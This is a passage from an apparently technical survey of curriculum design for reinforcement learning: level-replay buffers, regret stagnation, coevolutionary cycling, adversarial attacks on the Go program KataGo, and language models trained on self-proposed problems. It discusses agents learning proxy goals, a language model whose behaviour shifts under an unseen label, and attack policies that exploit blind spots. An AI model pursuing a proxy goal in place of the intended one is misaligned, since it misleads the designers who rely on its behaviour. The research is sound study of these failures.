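They tested the algorithm on number games with populations of 50 candidates and 50 tests, and measured each candidate's lowest number, which stops rising if any dimension is neglected. The hardest game had five dimensions, and each test examined only one of them. When a mutation raised one number, it lowered another 86% of the time, typically by more. The methods that replaced tests under the strict rule kept improving on all five dimensions, while the others got worse.

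The rule does not carry over directly to environment design. A teacher trains one network, and each gradient step combines the effects of all the levels in a batch, much like adding up scores. A designer could still apply the rule to saved versions of the student, but it is very sensitive to chance. If the old version passes 100 tests and the new version passes each of these 99% of the time, the rule would reject the new version 63% of the time, however much better it did on other tests. The designer would need to repeat each test or allow a margin.

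### Near-copies in the level buffer

Prioritized level replay can store many levels that expose the same weakness. In the version that Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) describe in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, a new level enters a full buffer if it scores higher than the stored level with the lowest chance of replay. The algorithm compares only their scores, so a near-copy of a stored level can enter. ACCEL deliberately produces near-copies by making small edits to levels.

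Suppose a buffer holds 50,000 levels. The top 100 are variants of one winding maze, all with cheese in the corner, and a maze with displaced cheese ranks 101st. Under the usual rank weighting, the variants together receive 46% of the score-based draws and the displaced-cheese maze receives 0.09%. If the buffer had kept only one variant, the displaced-cheese maze would rank second and receive 4.4%, about 50 times as much.

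How heavily the draws concentrate on the top-ranked levels also depends on a temperature setting, β, because each level's weight is (1/rank) raised to the power 1/β. The figures above assume that β is 1. With β at 0.5, the top 100 levels would receive 99% of the score-based draws.

The other terms in the sampling rules help only partly. The staleness term usually controls only a small share of the draws. The entropy term that Monette and colleagues added spreads the draws more evenly over the buffer, but it treats each variant of a level as a separate level. If 99 of 100 stored levels are variants of one maze, sampling them evenly still devotes 99% of training to that maze.

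A designer who wants to remove near-copies has to decide what makes two levels similar. Counting the squares on which they differ is a poor choice. Moving the cheese in a 13-by-13 maze changes two of the 169 squares, so an ordinary maze and its displaced-cheese version would count as near-copies, even though this pair separates the two goals. Comparing the best routes through the mazes would be safer.

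The effect of a crowded buffer on the student depends on which maze fills it. If the copies all have cheese in the corner, crowding can preserve the student's habit of going to the corner. This is an inference from the sampling rules, and the calculation shows only how strong the effect could be.

### The collapse of PAIRED's generator

PAIRED has no buffer, so the variety of its levels depends on the network that generates them. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* measured the entropy of the generator's choices in mazes and found that it collapsed before training ended, as the generator settled on a narrow set of designs. When the generator could place up to 60 walls, its mazes became emptier as training went on.

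The researchers tried three remedies. The first was an entropy bonus, which rewards the generator and both students for varying their choices. The second was imitation, in which the protagonist learns partly by copying the antagonist. The third replaced the learned generator with random edits of the kind ACCEL uses. The table shows average success rates for the first two on 12 test mazes, after training with a fixed budget of 25 walls.

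| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED with imitation | 18% |
| PAIRED with entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED with both | 59% |
| Robust prioritized level replay | 64% |

Imitation alone did not help the students, but it helped once the bonus had restored some variety. In mazes with up to 60 walls, students trained with random edits did worse than those trained with the bonus.

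In car racing, PAIRED's drift towards simpler tracks had a different cause. The protagonist's return stayed below the antagonist's throughout training. After five million steps, the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist, trained on the same data with the same algorithm, drove easily. Because this gap persisted on easy tracks, the generator had no incentive to build anything else. It had found a real weakness, but practising on those tracks did not help the protagonist. An entropy bonus was enough to prevent this, and adding imitation between the two agents in both directions produced better drivers than robust prioritized level replay.

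These are clear cases of a missing skill. A collapsed generator could also affect goals, because it decides where the target goes. If it settled on one position, it could create the same false association that the designers of the CoinRun experiment built in by hand, even though the maze's rules allowed the target anywhere. This would last only while the protagonist did worse than the antagonist on those levels. The researchers measured success rates but did not look for such an association.

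### Regret stagnation

A teacher can also fix on a weakness that no student could remove. Beukman and colleagues illustrate this with a T-maze, in which the student reaches a junction and cannot see whether the target is to the left or right. The student earns 1 for reaching the target and loses 1 for failing. The teacher can also choose ordinary mazes, where success earns at most 0.9 and failure earns nothing.

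In a T-maze, a student that goes left with probability p has a regret of 2p when the target is on the right and 2(1 − p) when it is on the left. At least one of these is always 1 or more, and both are 1 when p = 1/2. Regret on an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so a teacher that always chose the level with the highest regret would choose T-mazes throughout training, even if the student failed every ordinary maze.

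Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation. Minimax regret does not prevent it, because the worst-case regret is 1 whatever the student does in ordinary mazes. A student that picked a direction at random in the T-mazes and stood still everywhere else would have a minimax-regret policy.

On this set of levels, robust prioritized level replay with exact regret trained the student almost exclusively on T-mazes, and the student did poorly on ordinary test mazes. In another version, the teacher could blindfold the student, and it did so on nearly every level. These students still solved many of the test mazes, so training on the wrong levels did not prevent all useful learning.

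A game with 64 levers gave a starker result. The correct lever gives a reward of 1, and every other lever gives −1. If the teacher hides which lever is correct, the rewards and penalties are ten times larger. Guessing at random then has a regret of about 19.7, whereas regret is at most 2 when the answer is visible. The regret-seeking teacher almost always hid the answer, and its students failed even when they could see which lever was correct.

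### The remedy for stagnation

The remedy that Beukman and colleagues propose works through the levels in order of regret:

1. Train the student and teacher until the worst-case regret stops falling.
2. Fix the student's behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the teacher has been using.
3. Remove those levels, and train on the rest with a new teacher, changing the student's behaviour only in other situations.
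4. Repeat until a teacher has used every level.

In the example, the student first learns to turn left or right at random in T-mazes. The teacher then has to choose ordinary mazes, and the student learns to solve them. The rule is roughly lexicographic. The highest regret counts first, and later levels break ties between policies that are equal on it. The rule is not strictly lexicographic because it improves behaviour only where the student can tell the remaining levels apart from the earlier ones.

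The researchers prove that each round preserves the minimax-regret guarantee and the regret on earlier levels, and never raises the worst regret on the remaining levels. The proof assumes that each round reaches equilibrium. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates equilibrium by training for a fixed number of steps in each round. It keeps a separate buffer for each round but uses one network, which it updates only on the parts of an attempt that could not have come from an earlier buffer.

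ReMiDi solved the lever game perfectly when the answer was visible and guessed as well as the other students when it was hidden. It also did better in the mazes. In a robotics test, the teacher could choose between walking tasks and tasks that required guessing an arbitrary action. A simulated four-legged robot averaged a walking return of 257 with ReMiDi and −50 with robust prioritized level replay. For a two-legged walker, the averages were 344 and 126.

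These experiments were built to contain a lot of irreducible regret. ReMiDi also needs to know which situations each set of levels can produce, which is often impractical. Beukman and colleagues say that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because a single policy can often do well on every level. Another reason is that current methods estimate regret imperfectly, so they don't always find the levels that would cause stagnation. Better estimates could therefore make it more common.

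Switching to the learnability score would not solve the problem. A student that guesses which way to turn succeeds half the time, which gives a T-maze the maximum learnability of 0.25. The best-return estimate doesn't help either. The critic correctly predicts an average return of 0, but the best return so far is 1, so the score stays at 1 indefinitely. A teacher that scored levels by recent improvement would stop choosing the T-maze, because the student's average return there no longer rises.

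In the experiments, agents failed to learn certain skills, but the same arithmetic applies to goals. Suppose some of the ordinary mazes have displaced cheese. A corner-seeking mouse has a regret of at most 0.9 on them, so a teacher that always maximizes regret would choose T-mazes instead and never correct the mouse. This would happen even if the teacher measured regret exactly, because the guarantee for hidden levels is weaker by the amount of irreducible regret. ReMiDi should correct the mouse in its second round, when the displaced-cheese mazes have some of the highest remaining regret, but nobody appears to have tested this.

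### When the curriculum changes the odds

Hidden information causes another problem if the student has to guess it. In a game that Jiang and colleagues designed, the student crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors on the way, and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and the student cannot tell which. A correct apple earns a reward of 3, a correct banana earns 10, and a mistake earns nothing.

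Suppose the apple is correct on 80% of levels in deployment, but the teacher shows the student equal numbers of apple and banana levels.

| Odds (apple : banana) | Average reward for the apple | Average reward for the banana | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True odds, 80:20 | 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 | 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 | Apple |
| Curriculum odds, 50:50 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 10 = 5.0 | Banana |

The student learns to eat the banana and earns 2.0 in deployment when it could have earned 2.4. A much smaller change in the odds would have had the same effect, because the banana becomes the better choice once the apple is correct on fewer than 10/13 (about 77%) of levels. Jiang and colleagues call this curriculum-induced covariate shift.

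A regret-seeking teacher tends to shift the odds in this game. If the student settles on bananas, it has regret only on apple levels, so the teacher favours those. Once the student switches to apples, the teacher favours banana levels. At the experiment's true odds of 70:30, the banana is the better choice, with an average reward of 3.0. Under robust prioritized level replay, the share of apple levels swung widely, and the students did worse than those trained with domain randomization. Students did best when the teacher chose the rooms but the correct fruit was drawn at the true odds.

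Drawing hidden facts at their true odds can leave the student with too little practice on rare ones. Jiang and colleagues studied this problem with a racing car on tracks with invisible black ice, which covered about 6% of the track on average. Their algorithm, SAMPLR, lets the teacher choose icy tracks but corrects the odds at each step. It copies the car's current state into a second simulator, redraws the ice ahead according to the true odds and what the car has met so far, and trains the student on what happens there. The table gives average returns on test tracks.

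| Training method | True odds of ice | 40% ice |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 581 | 95 |
| Robust prioritized level replay | 543 | 43 |
| The same, with ice drawn at the true odds | 618 | 75 |
| SAMPLR | 616 | 195 |

SAMPLR matched the best result at the true odds and did much better on very icy tracks. It requires the true odds and a simulator that the designer can set to any state.

The uncorrected teacher showed less ice than random sampling did, probably because a car can earn more reward on a clear track and therefore has more to lose there. This is surprising, since one might expect an adversary to show too much ice and produce an overly cautious driver. A designer cannot assume that an adversarial curriculum exaggerates danger, and should compare how often each hidden fact occurs in training with how often it really occurs.

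The fruit-eating student has something like a wrong belief. It can reach either fruit, and its choice would be right if the curriculum's odds were the real ones. But from behaviour alone, it looks the same as a student whose goal is to eat bananas. A visible sign marking the correct fruit would help distinguish them, but only if the student had learned what the sign means.

Changing how often each level appears does no such harm when the student can see everything relevant. Jiang and colleagues show that the best policy stays the same if the student can tell from its observations which level it is in and the curriculum includes every level that can occur in deployment. If the cheese is visible, a teacher can show displaced cheese a hundred times as often as it really occurs without making the corner a worse choice when the cheese is there. But if the mouse has to search for hidden cheese,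 the same curriculum could teach it to search in the wrong places first.

### When focusing corrects the goal

The mouse needs a teacher that concentrates on mazes with displaced cheese. The larger their share of training, the less reward a student with a good average return can lose on them. The regret-based teachers that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied raised this share in most of their experiments. ACCEL's near-copies helped in those experiments by multiplying the few useful mazes.

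The copies still have to vary in the right way. If they all had cheese in the bottom-right corner, a mouse could do well by going to the top left when the cheese was there and to the bottom right otherwise. This may be one reason some mice in those experiments failed at particular cheese positions while handling most others. Miconi and Channon, in *The N-Strikes-Out Algorithm*, describe the equivalent in coevolution, where a solution becomes highly refined against its current competitors and then a trivial one displaces it by posing a completely different problem.

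A designer can tell helpful concentration from the harmful kinds by tracking the mouse's regret on the levels the teacher replays most. If regret falls, and the mouse's results on a fixed set of varied mazes hold steady or improve, the teacher is correcting a real weakness. If regret stays flat for millions of steps, the levels may depend on information the mouse cannot see, or the mouse may be unable to learn from them. Either way, replaying them takes training time from mazes where the mouse could still improve.

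## Cycling: when later agents lose what earlier ones learned

A teacher can find all of a student's weaknesses and still fail to fix some, if practice on one undoes earlier progress on another. In coevolution, this appears as cycling, which researchers often attribute to intransitivity, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### The intransitive numbers game

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, used simple games to study intransitivity directly. In their intransitive numbers game, each candidate is a pair of numbers, x and y. A contest compares two candidates only on the number where they are closer, and the higher value wins. Three candidates are enough for a cycle:

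| Challenger | Current candidate | Gap in x | Gap in y | Deciding number | Challenger's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | (0, 0) | 1 | 2 | x: 1 beats 0 | −1 |
| (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | 3 | 1 | y: −1 beats −2 | −3 |
| (0, 0) | (−2, −1) | 2 | 1 | y: 0 beats −1 | 0 |

The challenger wins every time, but after two wins the sum has fallen from 0 to −3, and the third win only restores the starting point.

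Such cycles are possible in this game, but Funes and Pujals prove that their simple one-candidate hill-climber makes steady progress, as in the focusing game, and does not get stuck in them. The result of a contest depends only on the difference between the two candidates, so winning changes follow the same distribution wherever the current candidate stands. After many wins, the candidate has moved by roughly the number of wins times the average winning change. By their formula, the average winning change raises x and y by about 0.12 each. Half of the winning changes lower x + y, by about 0.35 on average, but the other half raise it by about 0.85.

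Intransitivity therefore doesn't imply cycling. The outcome depends on whether the winning changes cancel out. If they cancel exactly, the candidate wanders at random. Funes and Pujals argue that, for a family of symmetrical games, this is still true if the algorithm picks the best of several challengers or requires each challenger to beat a fixed number of its predecessors. However, the changes rarely cancel exactly. The outcome is worse if the average winning change leads towards candidates that earlier ones beat, because the chance of losing to an early candidate then approaches 100%.

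The proof of steady progress also assumes that the numbers can grow without limit. In a bounded space, the hill-climber can approach the best candidate but never settles on it, because improvements become rarer near the boundary while harmful changes that still win remain available. Success rates can't exceed 100%, so the bounded case is a closer match for a nearly perfect student.

### Cycling in evolving populations

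Cartlidge and Bullock saw cycling in a matching game between 50 hosts and 50 parasites, each a string of 100 bits. Each contest compares the two strings only where the parasite has ones or only where it has zeros, and the host wins if it matches the parasite in at least 30 of those places. The more ones the parasite has, the more likely the contest is to use the ones. The chance is 50% with 50 ones and 88% with 57.

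In a typical run, hosts evolved more ones and beat parasites with many ones. The parasites then gained zeros, which moved the contests to the other half of the game, and the whole host population switched to zeros. The parasites switched back, and the cycle repeated. A host with roughly equal numbers of ones and zeros could have matched some parasites in either half, but the hosts kept losing one specialty as they gained the other.

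Cartlidge and Bullock tried two remedies. The first, resource sharing, divides the point for beating an opponent among everyone who beat it, which rewards unusual strategies. It stopped the cycling by splitting the hosts into two groups of specialists. Together the hosts won about half their contests, but each remained extremely vulnerable in the half of the game it had neglected. The second, lowering the parasites' virulence to 0.5, worked better. It produced generalist hosts because parasites that sometimes lost put less pressure on hosts to specialize. Each result comes from one run that Cartlidge and Bullock present as typical.

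*Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) describes how a longer cycle, with four strategies, can arise between predator robots and the prey robots they chase. Predators use strategy A, which beats the prey's strategy B. The prey switch to C, which beats A, and the predators switch to D, which beats C. But B beats D, so the prey go back to B and the predators to A. Simione and Nolfi say this was the most common outcome of earlier experiments.

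In their own simulations, plain coevolution of 80 predators and 80 prey produced no lasting progress in 150,000 generations. Later robots did not do significantly better against old opponents than against current ones, and they were no better than their ancestors against the final opponents. Either cycling or aimless drift would produce these results.

### Archives of past opponents

One remedy is to keep an archive of old opponents, known in coevolution research as a hall of fame, and continue training against them. Simione and Nolfi describe a 1998 experiment in which robots trained this way steadily improved against the archived opponents, yet were less effective than robots from coevolution without an archive. An agent can overfit to an archive as it can to any other training set, so progress against past opponents doesn't guarantee progress against new ones.

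Simione and Nolfi therefore tested changes on opponents the robots had not trained against. In each phase, ten robots evolved against ten opponents for 100 generations. The algorithm then ranked these ten robots and the original 80 by their results against all 80 opponents and kept the best 80. This removed changes that helped against the ten training opponents but hurt against the rest.

With this filter, both sides made lasting progress. A predator's score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the sooner it catches the prey. Predators from generation 150,000 scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. A designer who looked only at scores against current prey would have thought the predators were weak and missed most of their improvement.

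In *Global Progress in Competitive Co-Evolution*, Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) compared a later version of this method, called Generalist, with three kinds of archive. They ran each method ten times with the same computing budget, then tested the best predators and prey from each run against the best opponents from all 40 runs.

| Method | Training opponents | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
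|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Random past champions | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| Maxsolve* | Up to 25,000 past champions, without those that another outperforms | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Archive* | Past champions from ten separate populations | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Generalist | Current opponents, with a filter based on all 80 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

All four methods made progress in the long run, but only Generalist improved in every phase, while the other three sometimes got worse. Drawing the archive from ten populations helped, which suggests that the variety of past opponents matters. Removing outperformed champions made no significant difference.

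The comparison is closer to environment design than most work on coevolution is, because in the two simplest archive methods each side is a single network whose weights the algorithm adjusts along an estimated gradient. A single network can thus make lasting progress against an archive, though with setbacks. Even Generalist left weaknesses. One of its champion predators was effective against most prey but spun on the spot when it met one that moved back and forth.

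An archive can also hold just one past individual. In *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, Shi, Xie and Li (2025) judge each individual partly against a single past reference, which the algorithm replaces only when strict conditions hold. In rock-paper-scissors, the evolving strategies came very close to equilibrium with the reference and moved away from equilibrium without it. In a version with 1,000 strategies, the distance from equilibrium shrank by only about 4%.

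### Go programs and retraining

The board game Go provides a large test of whether more training can permanently remove a weakness. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary won 97% of games against the 2022 version by exploiting KataGo's failure to detect when a ring-shaped group of its stones was in danger. Human amateurs lose to KataGo but could beat the adversary, so the three form an intransitive loop.

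In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from hand-written positions with such rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This stopped the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary against the improved program, and it began to win again.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One trained an attacker and a defender in turn over nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the network's design was at fault. The table gives the main results from both studies. "Search" is the number of look-ahead steps the defender used for each move.

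| Defender | Attack | Search | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
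| After nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Freshly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Freshly trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Attackers beat every defence, although the defences increased the computation that attacks needed, and extra search often helped. The fresh attacker in the eighth and ninth rows needed less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender.

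The nine rounds give good evidence that these results are not cycling, although they might look like it. With at least a small amount of search, each defender typically beat every attacker from the earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to the defender's training data, which still included games from all those rounds. The defenders kept what they had learned but lost to variants they had not met. Attackers also kept beating earlier defenders, even though their training data no longer included games from earlier rounds, so losing old data does not always cause forgetting.

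In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the work, KataGo's developer points to poor coverage of rings in self-play, where they seldom occur even though they can vary in size, in the stones inside them and in many other ways. Each attacker finds one or two weak spots and misses many others. KataGo is still trying to win when it misjudges a ring, so the failure reflects a missing skill rather than a wrong goal.

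The weakness may persist. In August 2026, the Go champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that deliberately chaotic play can beat the best programs, even when the programs start with a nine-stone advantage, according to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The article gives no win rates, and the latest measured ones appear to be those of Tseng and colleagues.

### Can the regret game cycle?

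In environment design, the reward stays fixed, which removes one common cause of cycling. If the student can see the whole level, one policy is optimal on every level, and once the student has learned it, no other policy can earn more reward on any level. A student that stored a separate solution for each level would also never cycle, because learning one level would not change its behaviour on the others.

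Real networks use the same weights for every level, so training on long mazes can change what a mouse does when it sees displaced cheese. When levels are visible, cycling can therefore occur only if the network forgets in this way or is too limited to represent the optimal policy.

When levels are hidden, even a perfect learner can cycle. Take the maze with two corridors, where the mouse has to guess which one holds the cheese. It earns 1 for finding the cheese and 0 otherwise. If student and teacher take turns to make their best response, they alternate forever:

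| Change | Mouse goes | Cheese is | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Left | Left | 0 |
| Teacher moves the cheese | Left | Right | 1 |
| Mouse adapts | Right | Right | 0 |
| Teacher moves the cheese | Right | Left | 1 |
| Mouse adapts | Left | Left | 0 |

The equilibrium is for both to flip a coin, which leaves the mouse with an irreducible regret of 0.5.

Gradual learning does not solve the problem by itself. Let a be the mouse's probability of going left minus 0.5, and b the teacher's probability of putting the cheese on the left minus 0.5. Regret is then 0.5 − 2ab. If both sides take gradient steps of size η at the same time, the updates are

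a ← a + 2ηb,

b ← b − 2ηa.

Each step multiplies a² + b², the squared distance from equilibrium, by 1 + 4η². The two sides therefore spiral slowly away from the equilibrium until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1.

An entropy term in the teacher's objective can reverse the spiral. If α is the weight of that term, the teacher's update near the equilibrium becomes

b ← b − 2ηa − 4ηαb.

For α below 1, the spiral now turns inwards if η is smaller than α. With η at 0.05 and α at 0.1, the squared distance shrinks by about 1% per step on average, compared with growth of 1% without the entropy term.

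Environment design has already produced swings of this kind in the game with apples and bananas. They made the student choose worse when information was hidden, but they don't show that a student forgets how to handle levels it can see.

### What the convergence proof covers

The entropy term is also essential to the convergence proof by Monette and colleagues, which shows that training finds a policy that small adjustments can barely improve. The proof requires the following conditions:

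- The set of levels is finite and never changes.
- The teacher gives every level at least a minimum probability, and the student gives every action some probability too.
- The teacher's score is regret or negative return. The proof doesn't cover learnability.
- The student learns much more slowly than the teacher.

Even under these conditions, the guarantee applies only to the best policy that appears during the run. Monette and colleagues leave open whether the last policy is any good, so training could pass close to a good policy and move away again without contradicting the theorem.

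The number of updates in the bound is of the order of

Δℓ³/(α²ε²) + 2ℓ³/(αε⁴),

where ε is the tolerance, Δ measures how far the starting policy is from the best one, and ℓ limits how sharply the gradients can change. One part of ℓ is α divided by the minimum probability of a level. That minimum cannot exceed 1/N for N levels, so if this part dominates, doubling the number of levels multiplies the bound by eight. For a set of 50,000 levels, the theorem gives little practical assurance about a run of ordinary length.

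The minimum probability affects what a student retains because it keeps mastered levels in training. Monette and colleagues drop this protection in their working algorithm, which samples new levels at every iteration and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. They sample new levels because a fixed random set might contain few useful ones. In the survival game Craftax, however, a fixed set worked better. Random levels there follow the same distribution as the test levels, so a larger share are useful from the start.

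### The level buffer as an archive

A hall of fame keeps old champions even if the current agent beats them easily. A level buffer resembles one, but mastered levels are among the first it discards, because a level's score should fall as the student masters it.

The staleness term gives some protection against forgetting. If a run replays 1.6 million levels from a buffer of 50,000 and chooses 10% of them by staleness, each stored level gets about three such visits on average over the whole run. Each visit trains the student on the level and updates the level's score, which can reveal that the student has forgotten something. The staleness term cannot help with levels that have already left the buffer.

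Inaccurate scores can also help a student retain earlier skills. Rutherford and colleagues found that the usual regret estimates filled the buffers with levels the student nearly always solved. Replaying these levels wasted training time, but it also let the student keep practicing what it had already learned. A more accurate score would remove mastered levels sooner, so a designer who improves the score may need another way to keep them in training.

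Stored levels have another advantage when the teacher uses maximum Monte Carlo, the best-return estimate. Suppose the mouse once reached displaced cheese in a stored maze but later goes back to running to the corner. The maze's record still includes the earlier success, so its score rises again once the critic predicts failure. A new maze with displaced cheese has no such record, so its score is zero unless the mouse finds the cheese by accident. If the buffer discards a maze the student has mastered, the record of that success is lost too.

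### How a corrected goal could relapse

A regret-seeking teacher might correct a proxy goal and later allow it to return. This is a hypothesis that combines the features of level buffers with what coevolution researchers have seen in populations. For the mouse, it would work as follows:

1. The mouse heads for the top-left corner, so mazes with displaced cheese have high regret. The teacher replays them, and the mouse learns to go to the cheese.
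2. Regret on these mazes falls towards zero, and they leave the buffer.
3. The remaining mazes have cheese in the corner. They reward both goals equally, and the mouse drifts back towards the corner habit.
4. Mazes with displaced cheese have high regret again. When the teacher finds some, it repeats the correction.

The mouse's final goal would then depend on when training stopped. If the mouse sought the cheese for 30 million steps of each round and the corner for 10 million, a designer who stopped at a random moment would get a corner-seeking mouse one time in four. The mouse's navigation skill could improve throughout training.

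The drift in step 3 is the least certain part. On mazes with cheese in the corner, the reward does not push a cheese-seeking mouse to change its goal. The drift would need another cause, such as the corner being easier for the network to recognize than the cheese, or side effects of training on other skills.

Random change alone can make an evolving population lose a good strategy. Benford and Lehre (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Retention of Strict Nash Equilibria by Coevolutionary Algorithms*, prove that populations that have already found an equilibrium cannot reliably keep it if mutation is too strong. Their formula implies that, even with perfect selection of parents, at least half of all possible predator–prey pairs can stay at the equilibrium only if mutation leaves both members of a pair unchanged at least half the time. Gradient training has no mutation, but training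 on other levels changes the shared weights, which might have a similar effect.

How long a relapse lasts depends on how quickly the teacher detects it. In Cheese in the Corner, each update used 256 attempts of 128 steps. Suppose the teacher also tried 256 new mazes per update. If 1% of them had displaced cheese, it would find two or three per update, and a relapse would be unlikely to last long. If only one maze in 100,000 did, finding one would take about 390 updates on average, or 13 million training steps. With a score based on the mouse's own successes, detection could take much longer, because most of the displaced-cheese mazes the teacher found would score zero.

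### Evidence on relapse

The results of Abdel Sadek and colleagues count somewhat against the hypothesis. Exact regret gives a mastered maze a score of zero, so step 2 should happen fastest when the teacher uses it. Yet ACCEL with exact regret was the most resistant to the proxy, even when the generator almost never displaced the cheese. A teacher using exact regret would also detect a relapse at once on any suitable maze it tried, which may have kept relapses short. The main tests came after training, so they would not have shown whether a mouse temporarily lost the intended goal.

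Barzdukas and colleagues trained a language model whose behaviour changed under a label that was missing from training, while the skill survived. This gives some support to step 3. But they had prepared the model so that its behaviour under the two labels was linked, and a maze-running network may have no such link between its behaviour in long mazes and its behaviour when the cheese is displaced.

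Brown and Young's finding that early preferences survive later training is consistent with two outcomes. The mouse's early preference for the corner might survive the correction and guide its behaviour again when the correction ends, or a preference for cheese might survive a long period in which every maze has cheese in the corner. To distinguish these, researchers could first train a mouse to go to the corner, then correct it with mazes where the cheese is elsewhere, and finally remove those mazes while it continues to practise navigation. Testing the mouse at regular intervals in the last stage would show whether the corner habit returned, and how soon.

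The Go experiments suggest a precaution that takes little compute in the meantime. The defenders whose training data still included games from earlier rounds stayed resistant to earlier attackers, and ring positions in well under 1% of training games were enough to protect KataGo from a fixed attack. A designer could similarly set aside levels whose regret was once high and later fell, without needing to know which of them separate the intended goal from a proxy. Testing the student on 256 such levels after every 100 updates would add about 1% to the simulation that training requires. If its return on them dropped, the teacher could put them back into training, and the designer could restore a version of the student saved before the drop.

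## Language models trained on problems another model sets

Since 2025, researchers have trained language models with an arrangement much like Hillis's. One model, the proposer, writes problems, and another, the solver, learns by trying to solve them. The proposer acts as the teacher, and its problems serve as the levels. The main advantage is that people don't have to write the problems or, in some systems, the answers. Without supplied answers, however, a model has to judge whether a solution is correct, whereas in a maze the environment determines whether the agent has succeeded.

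### What the proposer earns

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with two copies of one language model and train them in turn. Each round has three steps:

1. The proposer writes mathematics questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. Reinforcement learning makes the proposer more likely to write questions that split the solver's answers.
2. The proposer writes 8,000 new questions. The solver again answers each one ten times, and its most common answer becomes the official answer.
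3. The algorithm keeps the questions on which three to seven of the ten answers matched the official one, and trains the solver to give that answer.

If a is the share of the solver's answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns

1 − 2|a − ½| − r,

or zero if this is negative. The penalty r is the share of the batch that closely resembles the question, including the question itself.

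*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which one model both sets and solves problems about small Python programs. The solver might have to predict a program's output, for example, or find an input that produces a given output. Running the program shows whether the answer is right. The proposer's reward is 1 − p, where p is the solver's success rate, except that the reward is 0 when p is 0.

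Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, train a solver to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each theorem the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a related and simpler one. It earns

(1 − p) · g,

where g is a score from a third copy of the model, called the Guide, for how relevant and clearly stated the new theorem is. The proposer earns nothing if the solver never proves the theorem or if its success rate is among the highest 30% in the batch.

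The table gives the three rewards, leaving out R-Zero's repetition penalty.

| Solver's true success rate | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Self-guided self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 · g, or 0 if among the easiest 30% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's reward varies in the first row because it measures how much the solver's answers disagree with each other, rather than whether they are wrong. If the solver gives the same wrong answer ten times, the proposer's reward is 0. If five of the ten wrong answers match and the rest differ, the reward is 1.

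When the solver's most common answer is correct, R-Zero's reward is much like the learnability score, since both peak at a success rate of one half. Absolute Zero's reward is closer to regret but, unlike regret, is zero on solvable problems the solver always fails. Its proposer gets the highest reward for problems the solver rarely solves.

*Learning What to Practice* (2026) keeps R-Zero's uncertainty reward and repetition penalty, and *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) adds a bonus for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree.

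### Scores that peak and fall

Huang and colleagues tracked R-Zero over four rounds with Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model. They checked the official answers against GPT-4o's and, in a separate analysis, Gemini's.

| Round | Average mathematics score | Official answers correct (GPT-4o) | Official answers correct (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71% |
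| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5 | – | 42% |

As the questions got harder, the solver's most common answer became less reliable. It was still correct more often than a typical single answer, which may be why the solver kept improving for three rounds. On the third round's questions, 63% of the official answers were correct by GPT-4o's standard, while the solvers from the first three rounds scored between 45% and 51%.

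Wrong answers do not fully explain the later decline. A smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round, when about 71% of its official answers were correct. The larger model was still improving when only 49% of its official answers were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training a model on its own output also reduces its diversity or amplifies its biases.

The paper's other results show no sign of cycling in the first three rounds, although a score that rises and then falls can look like it. On 200 questions from the first round, the solvers from rounds one, two and three scored 59%, 57% and 61%, so the later solvers had not lost what the first one could do. The paper does not report this comparison for the fourth round, when the average score fell.

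Results were worse when one model filled both roles. The model's mathematics score peaked after the first round, and by the third only 33% of its official answers were correct. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself.

### Narrow problems and lost signal

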